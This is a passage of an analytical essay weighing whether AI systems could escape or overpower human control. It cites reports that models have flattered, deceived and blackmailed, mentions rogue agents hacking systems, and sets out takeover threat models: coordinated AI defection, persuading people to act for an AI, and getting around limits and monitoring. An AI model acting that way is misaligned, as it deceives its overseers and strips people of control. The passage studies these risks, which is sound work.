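Researchers also remained part of the process, mainly using the models as assistants. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

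Researchers could help separate the two explanations by repeating the speedrun test with each new model at one, ten and a hundred times the budget. If extra copies and computing help less than claimed, a hundredfold budget should produce the same small gain for each generation of models. If there is a threshold, the gain from the larger budget should grow as the models improve. Researchers could do the same with tasks that need judgement, such as METR's design of evaluations, where every model so far has failed.

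Companies' output offers another test of whether human review is holding AI back. AI is already taking over code review, so one of the bottlenecks that He and colleagues found may soon ease. Releases and use should then catch up with the amount of code if human review was the obstacle, but not if writing code faster was never very useful.

The two readings also imply different futures for Anthropic's pace. If human decisions and computing power are the limit, the pace should level off, perhaps at two or three times the old rate, even as the models get much better. If AI is approaching a threshold, the pace should keep rising and people should step in less often. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. But METR looked only 12 months into the future and had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed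 several times during the investigation.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 for a relatively smooth takeoff, now thinks very rapid progress could lead to an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. An uneventful 2027 would be evidence against the most dramatic version of the threshold reading, but weaker evidence if AI companies or governments had deliberately slowed development.

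## Weighing AI's advantages against humanity's

An AI could think faster than people, run in millions of copies and know every field, and still leave people in charge. John Danaher explains why in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that discusses Sotala's list of advantages. The usual argument for disaster requires AI to be far more powerful than people and to have goals that conflict with theirs. Speed, copying and cooperation only make an AI more powerful. Danaher thinks these advantages make a reasonably strong case that AI could outperform people, but says someone still has to show that they are the kind that lead to an intelligence explosion or a disaster.

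People start from a much stronger position with AI than chimpanzees did with humans. Chimpanzees did not make humans, owned nothing humans needed, and could not stop humans from learning more.

### What people have that chimpanzees lacked

People already have language, science and institutions. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding calls symbolic language and cumulative technology "zero-to-one" steps, which a planet can take only once. An AI could improve on human physics, but it could not repeat the step from no physics to some. People can also reason about an AI in general terms, using what they know of computing, economics and the laws of nature. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't think abstractly at all.

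AI's breadth of knowledge reduces this head start in any field where a model can work at the frontier. General understanding also protects people less than Vinding suggests, since someone who knows the rules of chess and exactly how much computing a chess program uses still can't predict its next move. The advantage people get from their institutions is harder to reduce, because even if an AI has more legal knowledge than any judge, its opinion settles a case only if people give it that authority.

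Humanity also has the advantage of numbers, with more than eight billion people, but AI can reduce that advantage because it can be copied and can work faster. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* imagines a country of 50 million AI geniuses. At ten times human speed, they would do as much mental work as 500 million people, or about half the world's knowledge workers. This assumes that there is enough hardware to run them and that each copy can do a whole job.

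People build, own and power the machines AI runs on, and AI's advantages don't by themselves give it factories or legal rights. A million copies of an AI could design a better power station in a day, but people would still have to approve it, pay for it and build it. This dependence protects people less if they put AI in charge of the factories, the money or the weapons. Amodei considers AI's lack of a body the best counterargument to his own worry. He replies that AI could control existing robots and speed up the design of new ones, and that many people already exercise power over others they have never met. But a president can do this because other people accept the office, and an AI would need similar acceptance or machines that obeyed it.

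Some people might willingly give AI authority. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that some Anthropic employees have come to expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Others strongly dispute this view, and Amodei has rejected it.

People can also use AI, whereas chimpanzees had no humans working for them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This defence is weaker if the AIs guarding, say, a power grid are copies of the one attacking it. As long as AI does what its owners want, its speed and the ease of copying it add to human power, but very unevenly, because most people own no data centres. Amodei also lists the risk that a dictator or a company uses AI to dominate everyone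 else. That could happen well before any AI was able to take power for itself.

Developers select AI for being useful to people, whereas natural selection never favoured hominins for being useful to chimpanzees. In this respect AI is more like dogs than like early humans. A company can retrain a model that behaves badly, and customers can stop paying for it. However, training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, which may not be what people want. Amodei says developers have already seen models flatter, deceive and blackmail. Self-improvement could weaken this protection further, because AIs training the next model would do part of the selecting.

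Companies want AI that can plan for months, win customers and run projects without help. These abilities would be equally useful to an AI seeking power.

Finally, much of language models' early progress comes from imitating human work, and imitation helps less as a model approaches the best examples it has. Progress might therefore slow around human level, which would give people time to notice problems. Reinforcement learning weakens this protection in fields where answers can be checked reliably, so a model could go far beyond human mathematicians while its political judgement remained ordinary.

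### The training pauses of 2026

The clearest demonstration of human control over AI in 2026 came when companies paused their own training. Anthropic and OpenAI both temporarily halted some reinforcement learning that summer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). After another security incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). The restart covered both reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of the models (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

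In its latest delay, Anthropic postponed *pretraining* for its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic first wanted better security and better control of the model's behaviour. The delay was still in force in early December. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are following.

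Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. But Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

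*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for going slower so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up with what the models can do. Faster AI erodes human control by leaving people less time to understand one model before the next arrives. Anthropic is therefore trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on improving later models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

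A fixed wait has little effect on slow development and a large effect on fast development. If a new model takes *D* days to develop, and work on the next one can't start until *W* further days have passed, a company can produce this many generations of models in a year:

$$\frac{365}{D+W}$$

| Days to develop a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
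| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait would limit AI to about four generations a year, however fast research became. Most other human checks weaken as research speeds up, because a reviewer who needs a week for each model falls further behind as models arrive faster. The table exaggerates the wait's effect, since people and older models could keep working on the next model in the meantime. A company could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements and claiming that none of them advanced the frontier.

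Governments have legal authority that AI lacks, but they have used little of it so far. Amodei's proposals would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Until such a proposal becomes law, companies decide for themselves whether to pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that voluntary measures can achieve much. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same access that employees have, but he says evaluators have not received all of that access because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He suspects that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously.

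The pauses are still good evidence that owners can stop today's AI when they see a reason to, but they are weaker evidence about an AI that people had come to depend on. A company that delays a model nobody uses yet loses money and part of its lead. Stopping AI that ran hospitals, payments and food deliveries would harm the people the shutdown was meant to protect, so the owners might hesitate even if they still owned every machine.

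### How the balance changes with ability

How much these human strengths are worth depends on how able each AI is.

| | AI below human level | AI at parity | AI far above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What more copies provide | More of the work that AI can already do | Additional complete workers | Workers that can solve problems people can't |
| What people still have | Abilities that AI lacks, plus hardware, law and physical labour | Hardware, law, physical labour and AIs that remain loyal | The same, if they have not handed them over |
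| Who has the advantage | People, by a wide margin | Depends on numbers and coordination | AI, if its goals conflict with people's |
| Assumption that matters most | Gaining power requires the abilities that AI lacks | A large share of AIs would act together against people | Greater ability turns into power before people can limit it |

Real AI's abilities don't all move through these columns at the same rate. In 2026, for example, the best models were much stronger at mathematical proofs than at work that needed judgement. The comparison therefore applies to the whole set of abilities needed to gain and keep power, and an AI is below human level if it lacks any one of them.

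### Below human level

People can control AI fairly easily if it needs them for something essential, and extra copies would not remove that need.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep an important role even as AI improves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing how organisations operate. Electric power took about 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures because factories had to reorganise around it. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with a growing share of human work spent directing and checking AI.

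They also distinguish intelligence from power. People are powerful mostly because of their technology, and AI is part of that technology. On this view, society should concentrate on what AI systems are allowed to do. Ordinary engineering offers many ways to limit this, such as giving a program only the permissions it needs, monitoring it, and shutting it down automatically when something goes wrong. A company can use these methods without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.

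The gap in 2026 between how much code AI wrote and how much software companies released fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. The most serious reply is that AI may be easier to adopt than electricity was. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from electric motors, but an AI that could do an accountant's whole job would need only a login to the company's computers, and any copy could start work fully trained. AI's speed and the ease of copying it would then shorten the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Some delays would remain, since a hospital would still want evidence that the system was safe and somebody to hold responsible when it failed.

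This reply assumes an AI that can do the whole job, so it concerns AI reaching parity with humans. Below that level, the main danger from AI's speed and ability to be copied is people using these advantages against other people.

### Parity and the argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AI could defeat people without being more intelligent than them. Human-level AIs could come to outnumber people, earn large amounts of money and develop their own technology. He asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who wanted to bring down civilisation and could act only through the internet. He says people would be right to worry about that population, and should worry about large numbers of AIs without bodies for the same reason.

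Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs coordinate against humanity, and leaves aside why they would. He grants that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but this does not reassure him much.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on coordination. Suppose that people contribute the effort of *H* workers to a conflict, AIs contribute the effort of *A* workers, and a share *s* of the AIs work against people while the rest help them. People have the larger side if

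$$H+(1-s)A > sA, \quad\text{or}\quad s < \frac{1}{2}+\frac{H}{2A}$$

If AIs and people contribute equally in total, the human side is larger unless every AI turns against it. If AIs contribute ten times as much, the human side becomes the smaller one once more than 55% of AIs turn against it.

People of working age would far outnumber Karnofsky's first 300 million AI copies, even if every copy turned against them. But few people would be free to join the fight. If 50 million did, about 58% of the copies would have to turn against humanity to outnumber those people and the remaining copies combined. If the AI population grew into the billions, as Karnofsky thinks it could, just over half would be enough.

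The formula counts only workers and assumes they are equally good at everything, so it leaves out weapons, factories and surprise. It does show why loyal AIs matter more as the AI population grows. People's own numbers protect them while there are few AIs, but once there are very many, AIs do nearly all the work on both sides.

Copying makes *s* likely to be either very low or very high, because a hundred million copies of a model might respond to the same situation in the same way, while a hundred million people rarely all change sides at once. A majority would be harder to reach if several developers had different models. Karnofsky considers this objection and replies that a balance of power between companies doesn't help if AIs from different companies coordinate. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle whether they would. A large group of agents cooperated without instructions that July,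 but they all came from one developer.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, accepts that AI may be dangerous but finds gaps in the standard argument. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), she objects to comparing an AI with an individual human, because an AI that matches one human has not matched humanity. A genius in the Stone Age may spend much of the day fetching water, while an average person in a rich country today can order drinks from across the world. The modern person's power comes mainly from what other people have discovered and built.

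The best answer on Karnofsky's side is that an AI starts with much of humanity's accumulated knowledge from training, and copying can supply the other minds. But neither training nor copying gives it the pipes, ships and shops. Grace also notes that people prefer to deal with those they trust, so even a very capable AI might find that nobody would lend it money or give it control of anything important. This holds only while people can identify the AIs they distrust and have good alternatives.

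Grace also tests the argument for AI disaster against corporations. A large company can do far more than any one person, and its goals often differ from those of society, but corporations have not taken over the world and disposed of humanity. If the argument would have predicted that outcome, it is missing something. But corporations consist of people, who go home at night, talk to journalists, and need the same air and food as everyone else. A company made up entirely of AI copies would have none of these restraints, though it would still need customers, suppliers and a legal owner.

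If AIs were only as intelligent as people, their numbers could still be enough to defeat us, but only if most of them worked together and people had already given them access to money and machines. Karnofsky makes a strong case that people should not rely on being more intelligent than AI. His case that AI would win is weaker because it assumes that AIs would coordinate, which people would be trying to prevent.

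### Above human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most pessimistic position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Training shapes an AI's behaviour but doesn't let developers control which goals it ends up with. A sufficiently capable AI would then pursue goals of its own, and few possible goals would be compatible with human survival.

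They think people can predict that the AI would win without knowing how. A person who plays a top chess program can be almost certain of losing without knowing which move will decide the game. They compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not anticipate what guns could do when Spanish ships arrived. They also think a superintelligence could manage without hands at first, because it could pay or persuade people to act for it.

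The Aztec example is a good reply to Vinding's claim that the decisive steps happen only once. The Aztecs had language, farming, cities and law, so the Spanish were ahead only in degree, and that was still enough for conquest. The example is weakened by the fact that smallpox killed a large part of the population and the Spanish had many thousands of local allies. Vinding could also answer that the Spanish won with the accumulated technology of whole societies rather than with better brains. That is true, but it is not very reassuring if AIs can accumulate technology faster than people do.

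Vinding also questions how much room there is above the best humans, using chess as an example. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of a game between them. A beginner is rated around 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and one estimate for a perfect player is about 3,600. On that estimate, the best human is far closer to perfection than to a beginner. Computers needed more than four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to go from beating novices to beating the world champion.

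But a small gap on this scale can decide almost every game. A player whose rating is *d* points lower can expect to score this fraction of the available points:

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

A gap of 718 points gives an expected score of about 1.6%, so the best human in history would get fewer than two points in a hundred games against the perfect player. Vinding's example shows that the human range is wide, but people competing with AI would care more about whether they could still win. Chess players also start with equal pieces. A grandmaster who starts a queen ahead can usually beat the best program, and people would start with nearly all the factories, land and armies, so the outcome would depend on whether they kept that lead.

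The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will far surpass people by improving itself. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that this claim needs unusually strong evidence because it predicts a long period of accelerating growth. He points to diminishing returns in other research. For instance, maintaining the historical pace of improvement in computer chips came to require about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Exponential growth in computing power has also produced only roughly linear gains in chess ratings and some other measures of performance.

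Thorstad's argument is strongest against a sudden jump from human level to something incomprehensible. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up is evidence against his expectation, but one company's acceleration over about a year doesn't show that such growth can last. His argument is weaker against Karnofsky, who assumes only that human-level AIs become numerous. It also doesn't rule out AI slowly reaching an ability well above people's, which would give people more time to prepare but leave them in the same position in the end.

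Amodei agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about much of what powerful AI could do. He says his imagined country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, but he disagrees about how likely it is to make that choice. He thinks people who argue that training inevitably produces a desire for power are treating a loose story about incentives as proof, and assuming that an AI pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers find instead that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, and that later training mostly selects among these.

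Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong reply: developers get this evidence from models too weak to take over, which people can correct when they misbehave. Once an AI is strong enough to resist correction, people may not be able to recover from the first serious mistake, and the AI's earlier good behaviour may not predict what happens next. Amodei concedes that models can behave differently in different circumstances and that a problem might not appear in testing. He still thinks that careful work can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he was wrong.

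The evidence gives more support to Amodei's claim that disaster is not inevitable than to his confidence that the risks can be made very small. People have limited experience controlling models that are better than them at some things, and none controlling one that is better at nearly everything. Yudkowsky and Soares have the same difficulty, because evidence from present models cannot directly show what goals a far more capable one would have.

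Narayanan and Kapoor would deny AI the power to do great harm, whatever its goals, so that safety doesn't depend on either prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI able to find weaknesses nobody else had noticed could get around such limits. Both positions are plausible because they concern different degrees of superiority. Restrictions that people can test and repair may hold an AI slightly better than its overseers, especially if other AIs help to check it, but they would be much less dependable against one whose methods people could not follow.

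In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz reports that they want these limits to change over time. Such a limit would require a way to measure the gap between AI and people, but current benchmarks mostly cover tasks with answers that people or programs can check. The limit would also have to specify whether AI is compared with people working alone or with people using AI. People with good AI tools could safely supervise a more capable system than people without them, but only if they could trust the tools.
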